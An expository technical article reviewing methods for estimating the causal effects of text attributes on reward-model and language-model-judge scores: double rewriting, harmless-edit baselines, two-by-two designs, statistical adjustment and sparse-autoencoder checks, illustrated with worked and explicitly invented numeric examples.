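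On ordinary data, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but it understated the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues report these effects in standardised units, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several supposed biases of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, including one towards length. RATE estimates suggest that the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the new model may penalise complexity as a side effect. A developer who relies on naive measurements can create a new bias while correcting one that was never very large.

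Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations written by internet users, with ArmoRM's scores for all three versions. The scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17. For the four answers that started short, the average effect of length is +0.029 when the original is compared with one rewrite and +0.004 when the two rewrites are compared. For the four that started long, the averages are +0.009 and zero. Eight answers are far too few for a firm estimate, but they show how a length effect can shrink when two rewrites are compared. Three of the four short answers scored considerably higher after being lengthened and nearly as high after GPT-4o shortened them again, so most of their gain came from better writing.

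The long answers are harder to interpret. They lost about 0.009 on average over the round trip, perhaps because GPT-4o removed details when it shortened them and could only add padding when it lengthened them again. If so, comparing two rewrites measures the value of padding, while people who complain of length bias may also mean the extra material that longer answers usually contain. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent length bias in these models comes from things that accompany length. A language model in training could still learn to write longer answers, because adding those things also makes an answer longer.

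A later study using double rewriting, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), found that some preference for length remains. It tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, it used 100 questions to test four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three general language models acting as judges. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean indifference. This length bias is modest compared with their preference for lists, which was 89.5 per cent, although the reward models' preference for lists was close to that of people.

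### Changes that survive both rewrites

The cancellation fails when the off-target changes depend on the direction of the edit. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on whether an answer gives an example, but rises by 0.01 points for every word and by another 0.5 points when the rewriter tidies the text. Adding an example always lengthens the text by 40 words, and removing it shortens the text by 40.

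| Version | Example | Words | Tidied | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 100 | No | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | 140 | Yes | 1.9 |
| Second rewrite | No | 100 | Yes | 1.5 |

The estimated value of an example is 0.9 points with one rewrite and 0.4 with two, but the true value is zero. The second rewrite removes the effect of tidying but leaves the entire effect of length. Starting from answers that already contain an example also gives 0.4, so averaging over both groups doesn't help. In general, the error is the average off-target reward after adding the attribute minus the average after removing it. With more responses, the estimate converges on the wrong value, and other rewriters will repeat the error if the attribute itself adds length.

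This is probably the normal case for attributes that add content. In one sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a nine-word statement about the benefits of exercise becomes a flattering 24-word reply that no longer mentions research. Any rewriter that then removes the flattery will probably shorten the text. The difference in reward combines the effects of flattery, length and the missing evidence. Starting with a vowel is unusually easy to isolate, since the rewriter can add or remove it by moving a few words.

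A second rewrite can't undo some edits. In one HelpSteer example, a user asks for a numbered list of hit songs and the original response gives five. The rewriter, asked to make the response less helpful, replaces the list with a single sentence introducing some songs from the 2000s but naming none. Asked to make that more helpful, it adds a friendly opening and still names no songs. The original, first rewrite and second rewrite score 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but 0.009 if we compare the two rewrites. The first estimate is surely closer to the truth, because the second rewrite isn't a helpful answer.

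The same thing happens across the eight randomly chosen helpfulness examples. For the seven whose originals were helpful, the average effect is +0.038 with one rewrite and almost exactly zero with two. In one case the rewriter cut a summary of anxiety treatments down to a remark about pills and talking, then asked for more details when told to make it more helpful. The rewriter's failure to restore the helpfulness it removed may partly explain why RATE finds smaller effects of helpfulness than the naive comparison does. Checking whether the attribute is present in the second rewrite, as Wang and colleagues do for their edits, would catch most of these cases.

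Errors can also build up from one rewrite to the next. If the first rewrite makes a text somewhat formal and the second makes it even more formal, u″ and u′ no longer have the same distribution. If the extra formality adds 0.3 points to the reward, the estimate will be 0.3 too high for responses that started with the attribute and 0.3 too low for those that started without it. These errors cancel only if the two groups are the same size. Bharadwaj and colleagues always start from a base response and strengthen the feature first, so this drift would make them understate the models' preference. A third rewrite would check for drift, because it has the same attribute status as the first and so should have the same average reward.

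The additivity assumption matters too. Suppose a friendly closing phrase adds 1 point to the score of a casual answer and 0.2 to that of a formal one. If the originals are casual and the rewriter makes everything formal, RATE will estimate 0.2, which is correct for text in the rewriter's style but not for the originals. This may not be a serious fault for predicting what happens in training, since the reward model will be scoring text from a language model anyway.

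Finally, an attribute may make no sense for some responses. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also answered some questions instead of rewriting them, until Reber and colleagues added an instruction against this. They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until the results look right, though they acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

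### Cost and later work

The second rewrite is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o, or about a quarter of a cent per review. The reward model still scores only two texts per response, because the original's score is no longer needed. Wang and colleagues' main expense was the reference judge, so a second rewrite would not have changed their budget much.

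Rewriting twice does not necessarily make the estimate noisier. A single-rewrite comparison includes all the variation in spelling and layout among the originals. If the rewriter's output is more uniform than the originals, comparing two rewrites can reduce the noise, so fewer responses are needed. A second rewrite is unnecessary for an edit like triple spacing, because code can make it without off-target changes.

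Other researchers have since adopted the method, criticised it or taken another route. Bharadwaj and colleagues are the clearest adopters, and they extended it by showing people the same pairs of rewrites that the models scored, with three people judging each of 100 pairs per feature. People may also prefer tidier text, so comparing a rewrite with the untouched original could distort their judgments too. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations, and reward models did so in more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon.

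*RewardExplainer* objects that methods of this kind need a list of attributes in advance, which may be too coarse to describe what a reward model responds to, and that they need new rewrites for every new example. Neither objection is about the accuracy of the estimate. The first is also weaker when an automated search supplies specific candidate attributes, as in the work of Wang and colleagues.

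The same paper uses a different safeguard against the effects of rewriting. It adds a candidate feature to the lower-scoring of two responses and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The candidate passes only if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal. Tidying raises the reward in both cases, so it makes a false candidate more likely to pass the addition test but less likely to pass the removal test. Among explanations that GPT-4o proposed for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, 45.6 per cent passed the addition test and 35.6 per cent passed both, so more than a fifth of those that passed the addition test failed the removal test. Some may have failed because the feature matters in only one of the two responses. This safeguard has the same weakness as RATE, because a feature that lengthens the text when added and shortens it when removed will pass both tests if the reward model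 rewards length.

Other researchers try to limit the unwanted changes or measure their effect, rather than cancel them. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language model judges, treats them as an error that must be kept small by checking the rewrites. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that an edit always combines the attribute with a particular wording, and they measure how much a harmless edit changes the output by itself.

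## Requiring the edit to beat a harmless edit of the same size

Double rewriting is meant to cancel out a rewriter's unrequested changes. Researchers can also measure the effect of those changes separately with a harmless edit, which rewords the text but keeps its meaning and leaves the attribute alone. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues argued that an effect should be credited to the attribute only if it is larger than the effect of a harmless edit of the same size.

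Their opening example tests models that answer medical questions, not reward models. They took 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference, swapped every gendered word, and checked whether the answer changed. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence of each question, the same model changed 14.1 per cent. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9 per cent is weak evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4 per cent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 per cent after the rewording, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The larger model does seem to respond to gender, but the effect is much smaller than 7.4 per cent.

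### Why an edit never changes only one thing

A language model receives information about a concept such as gender only through words. A researcher can change a patient's gender in a text by replacing the pronouns, replacing "male" with "female", or doing both, but each option also changes the sentence in ways unrelated to gender. Epidemiologists call this a *compound treatment* because it combines the variable of interest with the means of delivering it. Estimates of causal effects usually assume that every version of a treatment has the same effect. If the choice of wording changes the result, that assumption fails and the effect of gender has no single value.

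Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the literature on causal inference. The first is to define the treatment so narrowly that its versions hardly differ, which is roughly what minimal edits do. The second is to try many versions and show that the effect is stable, as Wang and colleagues do with three rewriters. The third, which Yang and colleagues prefer, is to accept an average effect across versions and check that it exceeds the effect of rewording alone.

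### Matching the size of the edit

The harmless edit has to match the size of the targeted edit, because larger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 patient descriptions reworded to different degrees. As the share of reworded tokens rose from 5 to 60 per cent, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent when the question was whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5 to 13 per cent when it was whether the patient needed a visit. Comparing a one-word edit with a thorough paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a long edit with a one-word paraphrase could make an effect appear where there is none.

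They measure the size of the targeted edit by counting token insertions, deletions and substitutions and dividing by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original, receives feedback on how much it changed, and has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target size. If every attempt misses, they generally keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In one case, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

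Paraphrases can match the size of small edits, but they often fall short of large ones. When the target was at most 5 per cent of tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases came close enough, but only 43 of 196 did when it was above 20 per cent. The rest of those fell short by an average of 27 percentage points. Tests of reward models would have the same problem. The mental health advice added to a five-word refusal came to 260 per cent of the original, and no one can reword a five-word sentence that heavily without adding to it.

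A simpler baseline puts the same irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," before every prompt. Even irrelevant text can have an effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that placebo labels on the answers shifted the verdicts of most of the language model judges it tested. With a reward model, the sentence must also not describe the quality of the response. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a reward model's preference reversed after the better answer gained a warning that it might be misleading and the worse one gained a sentence calling it helpful and safe.

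### Few of the medical effects survive

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a 2025 study reporting that gender and writing style influence language models' medical decisions more than those of human experts. They used four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. They compared each edit with the matched paraphrase on three questions, two models and five measures of change, making 120 tests. After correcting for the number of tests, only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

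The 120 tests provide less evidence than 120 independent tests would, because they apply five measures to the same answers from each of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The five significant results come from two of these combinations. The sample of 100 patients is also small, so the nonsignificant results do not show that gender has no effect. Yang and colleagues checked that their method can detect an effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. The check is weak evidence that the method can detect modest effects, because an effect this large would be hard to miss.

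Comparing the edit's effect only with random variation would have been much more lenient. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and in 14 of the 24 combinations the edit changed the answers by more than this variation. In 12 of those 14, the effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. A typical reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so rerunning it would provide no baseline.

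### Counting changes and measuring their direction

These results depend heavily on the choice of measure. The simplest is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer changes. Mutual information and the phi coefficient also use only the final answers, and measure how closely the answers before the edit match those after it. Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergence compare the probabilities behind the answers, so they detect a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 per cent, which the flip rate misses.

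Each divergence has a value for every prompt, so Yang and colleagues subtract the value for the harmless edit from the value for the targeted edit and run a one-sided paired t-test on the differences. A flip rate is a single number for the whole data set, so they use a *bootstrap* instead. They draw 1,000 samples from the original prompts, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's two edits together, and recalculate the gap between the two flip rates for each sample. The p-value is the share of samples in which the targeted edit did not change more answers than the harmless one.

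In simulations, the divergences detected effects far better than measures based on final answers did. When 99 of 100 original answers were "yes", mutual information and phi detected no effect, however large.

A test on professional biographies shows the same contrast with real data. The models classified each biography as describing a professor or a nurse. Yang and colleagues changed the gender to female in half the biographies and to male in the other half. They also fitted a regression to the log-odds of "professor", which gives the direction of the effect as well as its size. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 1,724 biographies, with the matched paraphrase as the baseline.

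| Measure | Based on | Shows which answer gains? | Gender effect beyond paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Final answers | No | +0.3 percentage points | 0.09 |
| Mutual information | Final answers | No | −0.022 | 0.08 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities | No | +0.004 | 0.00002 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Probabilities | No | +0.022 | 0.0001 |
| Regression coefficient | Log-odds | Yes | −0.55 | Below 10⁻²⁰ |

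Making the subject of a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 37 per cent, but most judgements were so lopsided that the answer stayed the same. The bias is consistent and easy to detect in the log-odds, but barely shows up in a count of changed answers.

The direction of the changes matters just as much when the result is negative. Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about decisions such as who should receive a benefit. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic changes they tried was significant against the paraphrase baseline. The five measures they used don't record whether the changes favour "yes" or "no". So the result shows that paraphrases moved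 the answers by similar amounts, but it doesn't show that they also shifted the average log-odds by 1.00.

### Three versions of each response

Yang and colleagues tested only the answers of language models, so applying their argument to reward models is an inference. The main difference is that bias strength is a signed mean. If a reward model reacts erratically to any change of wording, some edits raise the score and others lower it. These changes inflate a count of changed preferences but average out in the mean.

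As an invented example, suppose that every edit shifts the score at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the attribute adds 0.3 points. A researcher tests 400 prompts. If the researcher ignores the sign of each shift, the average is about 0.83 for the attribute edit and 0.80 for the harmless edit, and the gap of 0.03 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.04. If the researcher keeps the sign, the two means differ by 0.3, more than four times the standard error of 0.07. A researcher who copied the unsigned tests would therefore miss a bias that is easy to detect with the signed comparison.

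The harmless edit is still useful because a rewriter's unrequested changes, such as the spelling corrections that Reber and colleagues found, do not average out across texts. A rewriter that polishes every text will raise the mean reward even if the attribute has no effect.

The remedy is a three-arm design, in which the reward model scores the original response, a version with the attribute and a version with a harmless edit. As before, f covers the attribute and the fixed features, and g covers whatever a rewriter may alter. For a response that lacks the attribute, the three rewards are

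original = f(0, z) + g(u)

attribute edit = f(1, z) + g(uₐ)

harmless edit = f(0, z) + g(uₕ)

Let τ = f(1, z) − f(0, z) be the effect of the attribute. The gains over the original are then

attribute edit − original = τ + g(uₐ) − g(u)

harmless edit − original = g(uₕ) − g(u)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

attribute edit − harmless edit = τ + [g(uₐ) − g(uₕ)]

The original's term, g(u), cancels exactly. The bracket averages to zero if the unrequested changes affect the reward equally, on average, in both edits. The estimate of bias strength is then the mean reward of the attribute edits minus that of the harmless edits, and a paired t-test on the differences works as usual.

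The original's score cancels out of this estimate, but it is still useful because subtracting it from the harmless edit's score estimates s + q_k, the total effect of rewriter k's off-target changes. In the earlier example, where all three rewriters tend to make text more formal, harmless edits would raise the reward about as much as the worthless attribute appeared to, which would show that the apparent bias was false.

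A harmless edit could also help explain why GPT-5-mini's edits usually raised the reward most. If its harmless edits also raised the reward most, off-target changes would be the likely cause.

To control for the rewriter's habits, the same rewriter has to make both the targeted edit and the harmless one. Yang and colleagues took the MedPerturb edits from the earlier study and had GPT-5.2 write the paraphrases, so their baseline reflects sensitivity to rewording in general but not the habits of whatever produced the targeted edits. A baseline in which a program inserts a fixed sentence has the same limitation.

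### Assumptions and cost beside double rewriting

Both designs compare two rewritten texts. Double rewriting assumes that removing an attribute causes the same off-target changes as adding it, while the three-arm design assumes that rewording the text causes the same off-target changes as adding the attribute. The second assumption may be less plausible, because a model told to paraphrase will probably change words throughout the text, whereas one told to add a closing phrase can leave the rest alone. The instructions for rewording and for adding the attribute should therefore be as similar as possible, and both should tell the rewriter to leave mistakes in place.

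In the three-arm design, each edited text goes through the rewriter only once, so errors can't build up from one rewrite to the next. When the original lacks the attribute, the rewriter also never has to undo its own edit, which GPT-4o failed to do with the list of songs.

Testing one candidate takes about the same amount of work in either design. Both need two rewrites per response, but the three-arm design needs three reward scores instead of two because it also scores the original. Repeated attempts to match the edit size would add work to the three-arm design. But several candidates with edits of similar size can share a harmless edit, so testing ten of them would take 11 rewrites per response instead of 20.

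The extra edit can also add noise. If the random effects of the two edits are independent and equally large, their difference has twice the variance of one edit's effect, and the test needs twice as many prompts for the same precision. Averaging the scores of five harmless edits per response would reduce the added variance from 100 to 20 per cent of the variance of one edit's effect.

### No rewording is neutral to a reward model

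A reward model may also be biased for or against the paraphrase, which is probably a bigger problem than loss of meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword responses with as little overlap as possible. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and judged 39 valid, and a language model flagged only nine of 400 as possibly invalid.

But a reward model can respond to wording even when the meaning stays the same. *reWordBench* reports that some transformations hardly affect which of two responses wins but drastically change their scores. It also notes that putting a response in quotation marks keeps the meaning but might justify a lower score for style. The paper therefore applies each transformation to both responses and looks mainly at the ranking, for much the same reason that the three-arm design compares two edited texts.

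Such effects can also consistently go in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses and asked four language models whether each response favoured one of two people. The noise turned neutral verdicts into biased ones up to 120 times as often as it turned biased verdicts into neutral ones, though the imbalance was smaller in the more robust models. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Large, an old and small model. Paraphrasing significantly shifted its average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 of their comparisons on pain treatment.

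Yang and colleagues reply that an imperfect paraphrase makes their test more cautious, because the attribute edit then has to beat a larger baseline. This is true when the test compares the sizes of the reward changes, but not when it compares signed changes. If the harmless edits are clumsy and lower the reward by 0.3 points, an attribute edit with no effect will appear to raise it by 0.3. A sensible safeguard is to require the attribute edit to beat both the original and the harmless edit, and to report the harmless edit's own effect.

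Using several harmless edits also helps, but to a limited extent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that score a recorded sequence of actions against a written instruction. Averaging the scores over five rewordings of each instruction only partly removed the contradictions between equivalent instructions.

Researchers also disagree about whether to subtract the effect of a harmless edit at all. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) follows what it describes as the standard convention in research on language model judges, which counts any significant change in score after a meaning-preserving edit as bias. By that convention, a significant effect from the harmless edit is itself bias. Subtracting the effect is compatible with this view, because the subtraction only determines which feature caused the change. If harmless edits raise the reward by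 0.4 points, the researcher should not credit those points to the attribute, but should investigate why the rewording raised the reward.

The choice of harmless edit matters because the wrong one could hide a real bias. Triple spacing, for example, would raise the baseline by more than a point on questions about politics, even though it could seem harmless because it keeps every word.

A harmless edit that changes the same number of tokens can also differ from the tested edit in other ways, such as how much length it adds. In the earlier example, the reward model gives higher scores for length and tidiness but not for examples. A harmless edit that tidies the text and rewords 40 words without lengthening it would account for only 0.5 of the 0.9 points. The other 0.4 come from the extra length, which double rewriting did not remove either.

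## Separating the named attribute from what changes with it

Some unwanted changes are part of the attribute itself, so no rewriter can avoid them. Wang and colleagues confirmed, among other biases, that Skywork-V2-8B gives higher rewards to answers about made-up events when the answers include a brief quotation from a named official or agency. In one pair, a user asks whether an update to a video game secretly let PlayStation and PC players join the same games. The original response says that it can't verify this. The edited version adds that the developer stated "No crossplay changes." This edit introduces quotation marks, a named authority, an invented fact and something close to an answer, any of which could have raised the reward.

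A cleaner rewrite wouldn't help, because a quotation needs content and a rewriter with no source has to invent it. Since the invented statement appears only when the quotation does, neither rewriting twice nor subtracting the effect of a harmless edit removes its influence. Researchers can still test both adding and removing the attribute, vary the accompanying change on its own, adjust for it statistically, or look for it inside the reward model.

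### Adding to one response and removing from another

*RewardExplainer* tests each proposed feature, which it calls a mechanism, in two directions. A mechanism passes only if adding it to the lower-scoring response raises the reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers the reward. Before the edits, a language model picks out short phrases that show the mechanism in each response, and the rewriter centers its edits on those phrases.

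The table gives the percentage of mechanisms that passed in both directions, with three mechanisms for each of 300 response pairs. The trained explainers are small language models that learned first to imitate GPT-4o's proposals and then to favour proposals that had passed the test.

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | Proposed by GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
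| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, independently of the others, a quarter of the mechanisms would pass. GPT-4o's proposals passed at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points higher than that, while attributes from the fixed list passed at a slightly lower rate. Training helped even in the final evaluation, where the edits came from a different OpenAI model than the rewriter that supplied the feedback.

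But the coin-flip comparison is rough. On FsfairX, GPT-4o's additions raised the reward 45.6 per cent of the time and its removals lowered it 43.5 per cent of the time, both below the 50 per cent expected from a coin flip. If the two outcomes were independent, they would occur together only 20 per cent of the time. They occurred together 36 per cent of the time, so success in one direction goes with success in the other. Real mechanisms would produce this pattern, but so would a rewriter that can carry out some proposals and not others.

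The way the test selects responses could also raise the pass rate. If a reward model's scores depend partly on quirks of wording, the higher-scoring response probably has more of the favourable quirks. Almost any rewording would then tend to lower that response's score and raise the other's. Untargeted edits might therefore pass more than a quarter of the time, and their pass rate would be a better benchmark than coin flips.

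*RewardExplainer* includes untargeted edits, but it compares their quality, not their effect on the reward. Its two judges graded edits to 50 pairs of responses from 1 to 10. Edits guided by the selected phrases averaged 9.2 to 9.6. Without that guidance, the averages were about 9.4 for additions and 8.0 to 8.4 for removals, so the guidance mainly improved removals. Untargeted edits averaged 1.8 to 4.2, inevitably low because the editor didn't know which mechanism to change. The grades show that guided edits usually changed the intended mechanism, but not how often an untargeted edit would pass the reward test.

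A proposed mechanism can also pass the test because the edit improved something else. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed mechanism is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response rambles about wings and contradicts itself. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, but the edit also supplied a clear, correct answer the response had lacked. In the higher-scoring response, the rewriter moved the correct answer from the beginning of the explanation to the end, and the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This second edit is better evidence about the effect of answer order, because the response was correct before and after it.

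The sizes of the two reward changes can reveal this kind of problem, but the test uses only their direction. In another example, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has. Adding a clarification to an answer that said four raised the reward by 5.56, while removing the clarification from an answer that said none lowered it by 0.33. The test counts both as successes, but the first change is about 17 times larger, which suggests that the edit did much more than add a clarification. It probably also corrected the answer.

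### Crossing two edits made by fixed rules

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses edits made by fixed rules, without a rewriter, to test whether a reward follows correctness or formatting. A small language model answers questions, and a stronger model gives the probability that it wrote the answer itself. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. Training on this reward made the small model more accurate, although the stronger model was never given the right answers.

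One experiment used 100 correct answers in each of four subjects, along with three edited versions of each answer. The first version had a small error, the second had a line such as "### Candidate response" at the top, and the third had both. A fixed rule introduced the error, and an automatic checker confirmed that the answer was now wrong. This is a *two-by-two design* because it includes every combination of the two changes.

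| Subject | What the rule changes | Reward for correctness | Size of the heading's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | The chosen letter | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | The final number, by adding 1 | 2.51 | 0.78 |
| Python programs | Usually one operator or constant | 2.81 | 0.60 |
| Database queries | Usually one part of the query | 4.28 | 0.57 |

Correctness mattered more than the heading in every subject. This comparison is conservative because the researchers averaged the absolute value of the heading's effect. Random variation therefore inflates the heading's average, while it tends to cancel out in the average for correctness.

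Even an exact edit can change more than the named attribute. In the mathematics answers, the working still leads to 796, but the last line gives 797. The stronger model may be rejecting these answers because they contradict themselves, rather than because the final number is wrong. Changing the working to match would remove the contradiction but alter much more of the text. None of the small edits in the rules worked for 31 of the 100 database queries, so 30 were given a clause that makes them return no results, and one was replaced entirely. Database queries showed the largest effect, and these cruder edits may account for some of it.

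The design suits the quotation problem because it can vary what a response says separately from who appears to say it. In one pair from Wang and colleagues, the rewriter turned the response's own refusal into a quotation from a game studio, so a response can include a quotation without giving an answer. The rewards below are invented.

| | In the response's own words | As a quotation from an official |
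|---|---|---|
| Says it can't verify the event | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Denies that the event happened | 2.0 | 3.4 |

An ordinary test might compare the refusal in the response's own words with the quoted denial and credit the quotation with all 2.4 points. The other two versions show where those points come from:

effect of quoting a refusal = 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2

effect of quoting a denial = 3.4 − 2.0 = 1.4

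interaction = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2

The *interaction* is the amount by which one change alters the effect of the other. The 2.4 points consist of 1.0 for the denial, 0.2 for the quotation and 1.2 for the interaction. Reporting only the average effect of quoting, 0.8, would hide that this invented reward model barely rewards quotations unless they answer the question. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* reports such averages, so its results don't show whether the heading mattered more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

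Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many prompts if each of the four scores has independent noise of equal size, because the interaction's standard error is then twice as large. The design also can't separate the effect of quoting from the effect of fabricating, because both quotations in the table are fabricated. Separating them would require genuine quotations, and therefore questions about real events.

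### Adjusting for the rest of the text

When researchers can't vary the accompanying changes separately, they can measure them and adjust for them. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* adjusts for 22 surface features of each answer, such as its length and its share of hedging words. After adjustment, the correlation between correctness and reward for answers to the same question was still 0.16 to 0.40, depending on the subject. Those 22 features therefore probably don't explain the whole relationship, but other features could contribute.

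*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) provides a more general method. It distinguishes an attribute's *natural effect*, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from its *isolated effect*, which is measured with the rest of the text kept at the same distribution with and without the attribute. A naive comparison of existing responses estimates the natural effect.

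Their estimator combines two models. One predicts the outcome from the attribute and a numerical summary of the remaining text. The other predicts from that summary whether a text has the attribute, and its predictions become weights that make the two groups comparable. The estimate is unbiased if either model is right. Lin and colleagues judge the summary by two quantities:

- *Fidelity*, σ², is the average squared error in predicting the outcome.
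- *Overlap*, ν², is the average squared weight, which becomes large when the rest of the text nearly determines whether the attribute is present.

Smaller values are better for both the fidelity and overlap measures. If the rest of a response gives it a 50 per cent chance of containing a quotation, the response has a weight of 2 whether or not it contains one. If the chance is 99 per cent, a response without a quotation has a weight of 100, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate. A detailed summary usually improves fidelity but worsens overlap, because it makes the attribute's presence easier to predict.

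Any summary leaves something out, so Lin and colleagues also calculate how much damage the omissions could do:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

C_Y describes how much the omitted features would help predict the outcome, and C_D does the same for the weights. Researchers have to choose both values. Dividing the size of the estimate by σν gives a *robustness value*, which is the largest product of C_Y and C_D that could not reverse the estimate's sign. For example, if the estimated bias strength is 0.5, σ is 1 and ν is 2.5, the robustness value is 0.2, so omitted features could reverse the sign only if C_Y × C_D exceeded 0.2. Researchers can judge whether that is plausible by leaving out a feature they know matters and seeing how much predictive power they lose.

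Lin and colleagues tested the method on two data sets, neither of which involved reward models. On Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes, adjusting for more categories of words brought the estimates closer to the known effects. They also used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs and checked the results against a clinical trial. Most estimates had the right sign, but every 95 per cent confidence interval included both zero and the trial's result. One detailed text summary had very poor overlap, and compressing it to 200 numbers brought its estimate within the trial's confidence interval.

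If every quotation in a data set contains an invented claim, no adjustment can estimate the effect of a quotation without one. However, Lin and colleagues also define an effect for the texts that already have the attribute, and estimating it requires only that similar texts without the attribute exist. A researcher could therefore compare quoted claims with similar claims in the response's own words, even if responses without claims never contain quotations.

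Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) address the overlap problem differently in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They generate texts in which a chosen feature is strong or weak and summarise each text as an embedding. The full embedding almost perfectly predicts which group a text belongs to, so there is hardly any overlap. They therefore use *residualisation*, in which they predict each number in the embedding from the group and keep only the part that the group doesn't predict, and then adjust for what remains.

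Residualisation restores overlap, but it can also remove the information needed for the adjustment. In an invented example, quoting an official adds 0.2 points to the reward, and each unit of specific detail adds 0.5. Responses with quotations have two more units of detail on average, so the raw difference is 1.2 points. Residualisation subtracts those two units from the measure of detail, because the presence of a quotation predicts them. Adjusting for what remains still gives a difference of 1.2 points, although quoting alone adds 0.2.

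Feldman and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how far the other features still differ between the groups after adjustment and L measures how sensitive the outcome is to those features. In the example, δ is 2 and L is 0.5, so the bound is 2 points and the actual error is 1. The bound is useful only if the edit itself changed little else.

In their simulations, which used about 600,000 generated texts and a true average effect of 5, residualisation produced much less error than adjusting for the full embedding. But they built the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings, which probably removed most of the confounding in advance. The simulations therefore show that residualisation avoids the harm from poor overlap, but they are weaker evidence that it can separate an attribute from something that always accompanies it.

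### Looking for other changes inside the reward model

A reward model's internal activations may reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few active features, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. People can often describe what a feature responds to, so comparing the active features before and after an edit gives a list of what changed in the model's representation of the text. If the edit activates a feature for invented facts along with one for quotations, the researcher has another explanation to test.

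Researchers already use these features to study reward models, though mostly for other purposes. *SAFER* (2025) compares a reward model's activations on preferred and rejected responses to identify the features most relevant to safety. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for features that are unstable under rewordings that preserve meaning. The same idea could help with harmless edits, since a feature that changes after any rewording is weak evidence about the attribute.

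*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder for each layer of a reward model that scores steps of reasoning. It then finds features whose activity differs between normal steps and steps that earn an undeserved reward. It adjusts the score for these features using *backdoor adjustment*, which compares cases with the same level of a confounding feature and averages over the levels. A researcher testing the effect of quotations could adjust in the same way for a feature that tracks invented claims, provided that the feature sometimes varies independently of quotations.

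A feature that changes doesn't necessarily affect the reward. To find out, a researcher can set the suspect features back to their values in the original response and recalculate the score:

new activation = edited activation + Σ (original value − edited value) × feature direction

The sum covers only the suspect features. If resetting the feature for invented facts removes most of the gain, the gain probably came from the invented facts rather than the quotation marks.

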